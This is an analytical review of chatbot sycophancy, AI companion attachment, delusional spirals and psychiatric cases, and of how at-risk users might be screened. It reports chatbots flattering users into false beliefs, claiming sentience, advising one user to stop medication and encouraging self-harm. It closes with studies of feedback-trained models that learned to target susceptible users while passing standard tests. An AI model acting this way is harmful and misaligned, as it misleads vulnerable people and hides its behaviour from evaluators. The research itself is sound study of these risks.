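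Reactions to losing an AI companion show why the evidence is hard to interpret. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief over Replika to withdrawal, but notes that it may not be a diagnosable condition. An attachment theorist would call the same grief separation distress. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a feeling of "incompleteness" that some people have when they can't reach an AI system. That feeling could fit either account, or it could be the ordinary discomfort of being without a familiar device, such as a phone.

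A better way to distinguish a craving for chatbot conversation from attachment to a particular companion is to see whether a substitute helps. Another chatbot should satisfy the craving, much as a smoker will accept a different brand, but it should not satisfy someone who is attached. The people who rejected GPT-5 and demanded GPT-4o seem more like the attached group, although people also complain when a company redesigns a familiar email program. Replika's case is less clear because users lost a sexual activity as well as a familiar character.

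*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, builds on this distinction. It hypothesizes that the people to worry about are those who can't adapt when one particular relationship changes, and whose distress then lasts or disrupts their lives. It does not claim to have identified a disorder. A questionnaire developed with 1,259 people could help test this hypothesis, because it scores closeness to an AI separately from use of the AI in place of human contact. A widow who is fond of her AI companion and sees her friends every day would score high only on closeness.

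The comparison with fraud depends less on a diagnostic label than on whether people can leave. Judy, who called a fraudster every night, was clearly in trouble with or without a diagnosis. But a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped using it within about a year, so an ordinary user's bond is probably much weaker than hers.

### Users who recognise the flattery

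Most people who praise or mourn a chatbot say little about whether it told them the truth. Forum discussions of sycophancy are more useful on that question. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large ChatGPT forum for posts from the second half of 2025 about flattery and agreement. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments.

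Some users devised sensible tests for flattery. One gave ChatGPT bad ideas for his business and found that it supported every one. Others posed as a different person, asked another chatbot the same question, or noticed that the answer changed with the wording. Their remedies included asking neutral questions, telling the chatbot to challenge them, skipping the compliments and switching to another product. The more careful of these users were trying to get the truth despite the flattery, which suggests that not everyone who keeps talking to a flatterer wants to be deceived.

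One user was sure that a project would succeed, but lost all motivation to continue after learning that the chatbot tended to please people. This is expected under the deception account, since the user's confidence had rested on a source that turned out to be worthless. The discovery also hurt the user, who felt foolish, much as fraud victims do, and no longer knew what to believe.

Other users knew about the flattery and defended it. A person who claimed to work in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people in distress that it had taken courage to seek support. Others compared its manner to the unconditional acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. Noshin and colleagues found that people who valued such replies were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some credited the chatbot with saving their lives. The researchers conclude that removing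 sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

Their argument conflates kindness with agreement, but a chatbot can offer one without the other. It may be true that a frightened woman was brave to ask for help, and a chatbot can tell her so and accept her as a person without agreeing that her sister is plotting against her. Only the agreement would be sycophantic, but the two can be hard to separate in a long conversation. A user who comes for the kindness will also hear the agreement. One member of the forum described starting to accept the flattery out of loneliness.

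Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9% was negative. They counted emotional words, which is a crude way to measure opinion, so these figures don't show that users are evenly divided. Only 0.26% of the discussion concerned inflated self-importance, which may make delusion look rarer than it is. A search for words like "flattery" can find people who realise that a chatbot has flattered them and complain about it, but it would miss those who still believe they have made a great discovery and post about that instead.

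## Chat logs and clinical records of users who were harmed

Users who never noticed a chatbot's flattery don't complain about it on forums, so researchers must find them in other ways. Some users donate their chat logs after their beliefs have harmed them, and others are hospitalized and described in a psychiatrist's notes. The logs record how the chatbot replied each time a user expressed doubt, just as messages between fraudsters and their victims record how the fraudsters replied.

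The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 delusional spirals, according to Chandra and colleagues. The New York Times reported two of the best-known cases, those of Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, in 2025.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 his son showed him a video about the number pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain it. The conversation moved on to physics. When Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT praised the insight. Over the following days it helped him turn the remark into a theory, named it "chronoarithmics", and told him the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and the internet.

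Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked early on whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He pointed out that he had not finished high school, and it reassured him about that too. He told friends about the theory, and some found it exciting. At ChatGPT's urging, he also wrote to security agencies and other experts, but hardly anyone answered. After three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT with this answer, and it eventually admitted the discovery was not real.

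Brooks had the first idea, but most of the theory and nearly all the reasons to believe it came from ChatGPT. He wrote about 90,000 words to it and received more than a million in reply. His repeated questions suggest that he wanted the truth, but he asked most of them of ChatGPT, the source he was doubting, like the woman who asked her "general" about the Nigerian airline. When Gemini, an independent source, contradicted him, he accepted its answer, although that meant giving up his discovery. Someone who wanted above all to keep the belief could easily have found fault with Gemini.

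Gemini seems to have helped Brooks because it was responding without his earlier conversation with ChatGPT, not simply because it was franker. When The New York Times later gave Gemini and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, parts of that conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

### Eugene Torres

Torres, an accountant in New York who also had no history of psychosis, first used ChatGPT for office tasks. In May 2025, during a painful breakup, he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT first discussed the idea, then eventually told him he was one of a few souls sent into a false world to wake it from within. It advised him to stop taking his prescribed medicines, take more ketamine and see as few people as possible. He followed the advice and at times talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day.

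After about a week he began to suspect that ChatGPT was lying, and he demanded the truth. It confessed, "I lied. I manipulated." It claimed that it had done the same to twelve other people but had since reformed, and it encouraged him to tell journalists. His case became known because he did. When the New York Times published its article, he still believed that he was talking to a sentient machine and had to stop OpenAI from removing the machine's new morality.

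ChatGPT's confession was probably as sycophantic as its original story, because Torres had said he thought it was manipulating him and it agreed. Like the message Carol received from "Daniel" after the police had exposed him, the confession acknowledged the deceit and then gave the victim a new reason to stay.

Torres raised the subject of simulation, but ChatGPT made the theory about him. He may have been more willing to accept this because he was unhappy and wanted his life to amount to more. Unlike Brooks, he had no second opinion to compare with the chatbot's, partly because he had followed its advice to avoid people. He took his doubts only to ChatGPT and ended up replacing one false belief with another.

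### What the logs of 19 users contain

Jared Moore, a researcher at Stanford, and colleagues collected a larger set of logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The set contains 391,562 messages from 19 users, in 4,761 conversations, and two of the users account for nearly half of the messages. Some users answered a public appeal for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and others came through the Human Line Project or journalists.

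After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model then read every message, along with the three before it, and judged which codes applied. Human raters checked 560 of these judgements. In the 280 judgements of randomly chosen messages, the model found the behaviour 49 times, while a majority of the raters found it 25 times. The study's percentages are therefore rough, and many are probably too high.

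According to this count, chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they themselves had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. Moore and colleagues classify more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic in one passage and more than 80% in another. But this category includes messages that just restate what the user said, which a good listener also does. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in all but one of the logs.

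Some users worked to maintain their belief. One asked for wording that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Another, who had fallen in love with a chatbot, asked it to disregard reality. Such requests are hard to explain as misplaced trust in an unreliable source.

In other logs the chatbot seems more responsible for the user's belief. One user came to believe they could see into the future after a chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against what they had come to believe. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

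Pleasant beliefs were more common than frightening ones. Nine logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, nine involved a belief that the chatbot was sentient and four involved supernatural powers, while only three involved a feeling of being watched. The theory of motivated belief predicts this pattern. But nobody counted how often these users raised frightening subjects, and people who feel watched may be less willing to send their private conversations to a university.

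#### Love and longer conversations

Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at a similar point. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

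Romance may keep people talking, as it kept Judy talking to her fraudster every night. But users who already feel attached are more likely to declare their love and to stay for hours. Researchers can't use the logs to separate these explanations, because no one randomly assigned which users' chatbots declared love.

Romantic delusions can also involve the broken appointments common in romance fraud. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles who went to the beach one evening in April 2025 to meet Aven, supposedly another writer, who never came. Her evening closely resembles Pam's at the airport, except that Pam's fraudster had a reason to invent the visit.

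#### Users in crisis

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or directed users to help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

Most of the messages that the researchers could trace to a specific model involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. But *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots conversation histories from 18 users who had experienced delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still showed many of the same behaviours.

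Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They also had no logs from people who talked to a chatbot as much as the harmed users did but came to no harm. Such people may receive as much flattery and as many declarations of love. If so, something else must explain why only some users become deluded.

### Who started the belief and who kept it going

A chatbot that repeats a delusion may only be echoing a user who would have held it anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 users recruited in much the same way. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. This difference alone doesn't show that the chatbots were leading, because a long reply is more likely to contain an endorsement than a short question.

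The researchers therefore looked at the order of the messages. In their statistical model, each endorsement makes later endorsements more likely, and this effect then fades. Users and chatbots can each affect the other's later messages as well as their own. The table gives the initial strength of each effect, how many of the affected speaker's turns it takes to fall by half, and how much it multiplied the odds of an endorsement, averaged over all the messages.

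| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns to lose half | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

A user's endorsement had by far the strongest immediate effect, but it faded within a turn or two. Chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted slightly longer. The largest average effect was the one chatbots had on their own later messages. This makes sense because a language model generates each reply from the earlier conversation, so one grandiose answer makes the next more likely. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to cause sharp rises in delusion and chatbots tend to sustain them.

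This could explain why Brooks got a sensible answer from Gemini in a new conversation, while the New York Times, which continued the old conversation, did not. It also suggests that starting a new conversation would often help, though the user who kept pasting the same words into new conversations was undoing that protection.

The evidence that chatbots influenced users is weaker than the evidence that users influenced chatbots. The model fitted the data significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, but with about 180,000 user messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant. The order of messages can also be misleading, because a user who was becoming convinced of a belief might first hint at it in ways the software didn't count as endorsements. If the chatbot responded to the hints by endorsing the belief before the user stated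 it outright, it would look as if the chatbot had led the user to the belief. An experiment could rule this out, but trying to make people deluded would be unethical.

The model also does not identify who first thought of the belief, because it measures only what raised or sustained the rate of endorsements. A user who pushes the rate up sharply may be repeating something the chatbot suggested the week before.

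### The amplification spiral

In June 2026, psychiatrists in Britain and Germany proposed that chatbots and users might build delusions together through an "amplification spiral". *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) describes the three chatbot features that combine in this spiral. The first is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot adopts the user's vocabulary and style. People tend to trust those who talk as they do, so users may feel that the chatbot shares their way of seeing things. The second is highly personal material, which can make a general idea seem to be about the user. The third is sycophancy, which removes the objections that a friend might have raised.

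Torres's case illustrates the second feature. Millions of people have read about the simulation theory without concluding that they had a mission, but the chatbot told Torres that he was one of the chosen, which a book can't do for its reader. People have long had delusions involving television and radio, but neither could reply to them.

The proposal adds two features to the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which sycophancy was enough to mislead an ideal reasoner. It leaves out the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, which Mehta and colleagues found to be the largest influence. The proposal is still a hypothesis. The researchers stress this, according to Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’*, which also reports that no published case has yet shown that a chatbot caused a delusion. Short experiments could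 at least test whether imitating people's language makes them trust false but harmless claims more.

### Psychiatric patients

Doctors can diagnose the patient and ask about earlier illness, but unlike the researchers who collect chat logs, they seldom see the conversations.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, is the most detailed records study. Researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept the 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read their notes and judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use seemed to have made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but nothing in their notes showed that they had talked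 to a chatbot.

The 61% reported in headlines is the share of cases that involved a first episode of psychosis (17 of the 28 patients), not the share of people in a first episode who had trouble with chatbots. The hospital treated 215,712 people for mental-health problems in that period, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), so the 28 make up about one patient in 7,700.

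The true proportion is probably higher, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it or the doctor asks. This could also inflate the share of first episodes, because a doctor trying to explain a sudden breakdown has more reason to ask what has changed in the patient's life than one who has treated the same illness for ten years. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that only three of the 17 patients who used AI without apparent harm (17.6%) were in a first episode. The difference is large, but the sample is too small to show how much of it comes from the doctors' questions.

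Most of the cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which the researchers describe as a more sycophantic model. The timing is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because more than half of the period they searched came after the release and many more people were using chatbots by then.

#### Whether the illness came first

The Vanderbilt raters also judged the chatbot's role, using four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues had proposed. Lehrer explains them in *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*. A catalyst brings on symptoms in someone who was previously well. An amplifier worsens existing or emerging symptoms. A co-author develops a harmful story with the user, and an object is merely what the delusion is about.

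The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases and, according to Lee, as a catalyst in only three. On this evidence, the illness usually started the false belief and the chatbot made it worse. Torous says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that clinics see something very different from what worries the press. Brooks and Torres, who had no history of psychosis, would look like catalyst cases. But a first episode of psychosis often develops gradually, and a doctor who meets the patient at the end of it may struggle to tell whether the odd ideas began before the long conversations.

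*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the case of "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression and anxiety but not of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left a digital version of himself behind. ChatGPT warned her that it could not bring him back, but as she pressed it, it also offered supposed traces of him and told her she was not crazy. She became deluded and needed hospital treatment.

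Ms. A started the search and kept it going despite the warnings, and it is easy to see what she wanted to be true. She also understood how language models work, so her case fits motivated belief better than ignorance. But severe lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis, and she was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder, so her grief can't be the whole explanation. Stevie Chancellor, a co-author of Moore's study, similarly says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can set off the decline in such cases but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

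### Ordinary conversations and how users rate them

Donated logs and medical records cover only people for whom something went wrong, whereas AI companies can sample from all their users. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two researchers at Anthropic and two from outside the company analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from eight days in December 2025. No researcher saw the conversations. Language models read them and looked for three ways in which a conversation might weaken the user's judgement: distorting their view of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

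About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. When a conversation could distort the user's view of reality, the chatbot most often agreed with something the user already thought, frequently about what another person was feeling or intending. It seldom invented the belief. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and few tested what the chatbot told them. The distortion usually grew as the conversation continued.

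In the severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, or that they were prophets or gods. The persecution cases are evidence against a simple version of motivated belief, since few people want to be the target of a conspiracy. However, many of these users were asking whether they were crazy, and may have been relieved to hear that they were not.

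To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken the user's judgement received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that seemed to go against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it.

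Users would be expected to give these ratings if they didn't know they had been misled, so the ratings don't show that people prefer falsehood. Someone who believes a false confirmation has good reason to rate it highly, just as Ruth trusted an adviser more after he agreed with her. Users felt regret when they could see the result. A partner's angry reply arrives within minutes, but a person who thinks he is a prophet gets no such prompt correction.

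In the same data, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the model, in its users or in who leaves ratings.

### How common the harm is

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania, of suicidal planning, and of emotional reliance on the chatbot. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes the last main source, a search of the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. According to Moore and colleagues, the search found 38 patients whose use of a chatbot may have harmed their mental health.

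| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Users in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users in a week | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Conversations | 0.076% |
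| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | Conversations | 0.048% |
| Vanderbilt study | Psychosis that a chatbot seemed to worsen | Mental-health patients | 0.013% |
| Danish study | Any possible harm from a chatbot | Psychiatric patients | 0.07% |

Three of the shares are about 0.07% only by coincidence, since each measures something different. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead, and their severe category includes replies that invented information as well as those that confirmed delusions. The Danish study counted patients with any kind of harm, which may be why its rate is about five times Vanderbilt's.

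ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimates, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million. But many of them would have been ill or suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were. These totals therefore estimate how many people in trouble use ChatGPT, not how many it harmed.

The companies' figures also depend on software that has to recognise rare problems from text. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would add 0.05 percentage points, which is most of OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. The software probably also misses some cases, because a person can hide a delusion or describe it calmly. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a belief like Brooks's over three weeks.

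To learn how much harm chatbots cause, researchers would have to compare people who use them heavily with similar people who don't, and record who becomes ill. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a smaller step, a plan by psychiatrists in San Francisco and researchers at Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories. For at least some patients, this could show whether the long nights of conversation began before or after the first symptoms.

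## Which users are most at risk and how well they can be identified

Most people who use chatbots come to no serious harm, so protecting the minority who do requires either identifying them or protecting everybody. Identifying them works only if they differ from other users in measurable ways before any harm occurs. Fraud researchers have spent years trying to identify likely victims, and their results show how hard this is.

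### Three harms with different warning signs

A user can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, fall into a delusional spiral, or let the chatbot steer them into spending money or doing something harmful. The people at risk may differ for each of these harms.

Researchers have studied dependence the most. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* reviews 37 studies and links emotional dependence to loneliness, anxious attachment and a tendency to see the chatbot as human. It links compulsive use to depression, social anxiety, low self-esteem, being young and being male. But most of these studies questioned people only once, and more than half used students. Yan (2026) examined 22 empirical studies in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* and judged that none gave strong evidence of cause and effect.

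Clinical evidence suggests that psychosis, including its early stages, is a stronger risk factor for delusional spirals than loneliness. But Allan Brooks went through one with no history of psychosis; he had an idea that nobody around him could check. A widow who tells an AI companion about her day may come to depend on it heavily without believing anything false.

A chatbot may be able to steer people who have no lasting vulnerability to it and no bond with it. If a traveller mentions that money is tight, for example, a sales chatbot can use that in its next reply. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance varied with how a chatbot framed a request, even when the task was much the same. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If susceptibility depends this much on the situation, a questionnaire answered in January may poorly predict how someone will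 respond in March, after a bereavement.

### The fraud and chatbot evidence compared

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, staged a fraud, which avoided the problems of questioning victims afterwards. They contacted 644 people around Chicago, with an average age of 86, posing as an invented government agency and claiming there was suspicious activity on their retirement-benefit file. Of these people, 441 never answered or called back, 97 were sceptical, and 106 went along with the caller.

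Those 106 people were less aware of fraud than the others and knew less about finance than the sceptics. They weren't lonelier, more depressed or more trusting, and their social networks weren't smaller. This suggests that loneliness doesn't make people more vulnerable to fraud in general. But a call from a supposed official offers no companionship, so the experiment can't show how loneliness affects people over two months of messages from "Daniel".

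In the table, words such as "moderate" and "weak" describe how well the evidence supports a factor, not how large its effect is.

| Factor | Fraud victims | Users of AI companions | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Mixed; clearer for repeated payments than for a first deception | Moderate for dependence, with cause and effect unsettled | A chatbot may add to loneliness through ordinary use, without any deception |
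| Social isolation | Weak; living alone matters in some frauds, but the amount of contact hardly does | Weak; many users have friends or partners | Offenders demand secrecy, while users may simply never show anyone the conversation |
| Idealisation or emotional investment | Moderate in romance fraud, with a small effect | Moderate for dependence and for seeing a mind in the chatbot | Idealisation comes before the fraud, while investment in a chatbot grows with use |
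| Sunk cost | Suggestive; some victims describe it | Weak; long-standing users were no more likely to stay | Victims hope to recover money, while users keep something they still find useful |
| Impulsivity | Mixed | Unclear; scales record loss of control, which may result from use | Frauds often end in a rushed payment, while spirals build over many conversations |
| Mental illness | Moderate for depression, which can also follow a fraud | Moderate for psychosis in spirals and for depression in dependence | Depression and psychosis are different illnesses and call for different warning signs |
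| Age | Weak; older people do not clearly fall for online fraud more often | Weak to moderate for youth, mostly from student samples | The risk may run in opposite directions |

Some risk factors, such as living alone, may depend on how a fraud works. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* compared 56 people who had reported a fraud to the Kyoto police with 99 who had never been victims. The victims were more likely to be women, to live alone and to go out rarely. But these frauds typically began with a call from a supposed relative or official, and people who are usually at home are easier to reach. Users of AI companions start the conversation themselves, so being easy to reach should matter much less.

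Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence for the common assumption that older people are more often victims of online fraud. They also cite British figures in which people over 55 lost nearly twice as much per fraud as the youngest victims. Those larger losses might give a bank good reason to watch older customers more closely, but they would be a poor reason for a chatbot company to do the same.

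Even the factors that apply to both groups may not identify many individuals. *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation* (Yang, Hackett and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys with 1,918 people in total. In the national survey, the need to belong explained only about 1% of the variation in reported exploitation, and being easily persuaded explained about 5%. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence. This is consistent with emotional investment being a risk factor, but people may also rate the relationship highly because they have come to depend on it.

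### Questionnaires that try to identify fraud victims

The Financial Exploitation Vulnerability Scale is one of the better-tested questionnaires. Its 17 questions cover topics such as money worries, confidence in financial decisions, and whether anyone might want to take the person's money. The developers chose questions that distinguished people who had been financially exploited from people who had not.

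*Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale* (Weissberger, Engel and colleagues, 2026) summarises how well the scale distinguishes victims from non-victims. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen victim scores higher than a randomly chosen non-victim, which is 50% for a useless test and 100% for a perfect one. It was 81% in the developers' study of 78 victims and 164 others, but 68% (margin of error 57% to 79%) in a new sample of 114 people. Such falls are common because questions chosen for working well in one group usually work less well in the next.

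Weissberger's team then tested a Hebrew translation on 1,281 Israelis. People who said someone had taken advantage of them financially since they turned 50 scored higher than the others. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the difference implies an accuracy of about 70%, close to that in the second American sample. In one of the team's four datasets, the two groups did not differ significantly.

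These figures come from people who had already been exploited, which could have caused their money worries. Poorer people also scored higher, so the scale may partly measure poverty. Weissberger and colleagues call for tests of whether the scale predicts confirmed cases. Leguizamon and colleagues compared a similar scale with later reports of fraud, but their study included too few victims to show whether it predicts fraud.

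The scale also flags many people. In *Perceived Financial Vulnerability Is Related to Perceived Cognitive Impairment and Living Alone*, Lichtenberg, Tocco and Moray (2021) found that 30% of 258 older volunteers scored at elevated risk. About one older person in 20 is financially exploited in a given year, so even if the 30% included every future victim, five in six of the people flagged would not be exploited that year.

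Different questionnaires also identify different people as at risk. Yang and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 933 people and sorted the scores on each into no, low and high risk. Only 420 people fell into the same category on both. One questionnaire mainly covers exploitation that has already happened, while the other covers how people feel about their finances, so they may be measuring different things.

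People can also misjudge their own vulnerability. One item on the Japanese study's vulnerability scale reads "I am confident that I will not be scammed", and agreement counts as a sign of risk. Victims scored higher on the scale as a whole, but they had to recall how they felt before the fraud. *Practical judgment in aging* uses a scale that a relative or friend fills in instead. This avoids the person's own misplaced confidence, but a relative can't report what the victim has hidden, as Betty hid her losses from her children.

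General wariness is no better as a predictor. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* describes a five-question scale on how people deal with telemarketers and with offers that seem too good to be true. In the staged fraud by Yu and colleagues, the groups differed most clearly in fraud awareness. But that difference implies that a randomly chosen person who went along with the caller would score lower on awareness than a randomly chosen sceptic only about 61% of the time.

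### Signs of trouble in chatbot users

The questionnaires for chatbot users are newer. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* identifies at least seven, each supported by only a few studies. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 20 questions for Chinese students about loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, using the chatbot to change one's mood, and harm. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-question scale that can rank people but can't be used to identify who has a problem, because it has no clinical cut-off.

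Yan finds that these scales generally give consistent results but measure different things. Some measure loss of control, some emotional closeness, and some how much users let the chatbot think for them. Researchers have not yet shown that the scales predict later harm or work equally well across countries and products. Yan concludes that the evidence supports monitoring people, but not diagnosing dependence from how often they use a chatbot or how attached they are to it.

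A good dependence scale could still miss a delusional spiral. Questions about withdrawal symptoms were not written to identify a man who wrongly thinks he can break the encryption that protects banks. He is also unlikely to report this belief as a problem, because he thinks it is true.

Companies could look for warning signs in users' conversations, and the simplest is length. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 404 people in which longer sessions were associated with problematic use, which was associated with loneliness. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment for one person and a main way of coping with distress for another. Checking for long sessions would also flag a novelist who spends all day revising a book with a chatbot.

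Late-night use might reveal lost sleep of the kind that preceded Ms. A's delusions, but a nurse who works night shifts would show the same pattern. Withdrawal from friends may be more informative, but a company can see it only if the user mentions it. These are reasons to test such signals against what later happens to users, but they don't show that the signals work.

### A worked example with a million users

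As an invented example, suppose 2,000 of a million users will come to harm, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Will come to harm | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 99,800 | 101,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 898,200 | 898,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1.6% of the people flagged are true cases, or about one for every 62 who would have been fine. The false alarms outnumber the true cases because the test flags 10% of the very large group who would have been fine, which is far more people than 80% of the small group who come to harm. The test is still useful, because someone it flags is eight times as likely to come to harm as the average user.

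This hypothetical test is much better than the fraud questionnaires. Suppose instead that a test had the 68% accuracy of the vulnerability scale in its second sample, and that scores again followed bell curves. If it wrongly flagged 10% of unharmed users, it would catch only about 27% of harmed users. It would flag about 100,000 people, and about 0.5% of them would be true cases.

A second test could narrow the group. If it were as accurate as the hypothetical first test and its mistakes were unrelated, about 11% of the people flagged by both would be true cases, but requiring both flags would miss 720 of the 2,000 true cases. In practice, both tests would probably draw on the same conversations and make many of the same mistakes.

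Whether to target protection therefore depends on how much it burdens the person who receives it. If a measure halved the risk of harm, giving it to everyone would spare 1,000 people, while giving it only to those flagged would spare 800. If the measure is cheap and harmless, such as making the chatbot less sycophantic, there is little reason to leave out the 400 people at risk who weren't flagged. If it is expensive but welcome, such as a conversation with a counsellor, it could be sensible to offer it only to the flagged tenth of users. Locking accounts or phoning relatives would be hard to justify when more than 98% of the people affected didn't need it.

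### Models that learn to single out susceptible users

A chatbot may learn to identify susceptible users without being asked to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs. Most gave higher ratings to sound advice, but 2% gave them to encouragement to act on the urge. The descriptions of these users included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

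The trained model encouraged the susceptible 2% and gave ordinary advice to the other 98%, which earned it the most good ratings. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change, because their questions didn't contain the hints that triggered the behaviour. An average over all users can therefore look reassuring even when a small group gets dangerous advice.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, whose weaknesses are rarely so visible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when users' weaknesses are hidden. They trained a small model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 forum posts about quarrels. Readers had judged the writer to be at fault in half of the posts.

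The model became more willing to clear all writers of blame, although it could still distinguish those who were at fault from those who were not. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users, it cleared writers who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking for honesty didn't noticeably help. Across the main training runs, the share of at-fault writers it cleared rose by 11 points when they asked it to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

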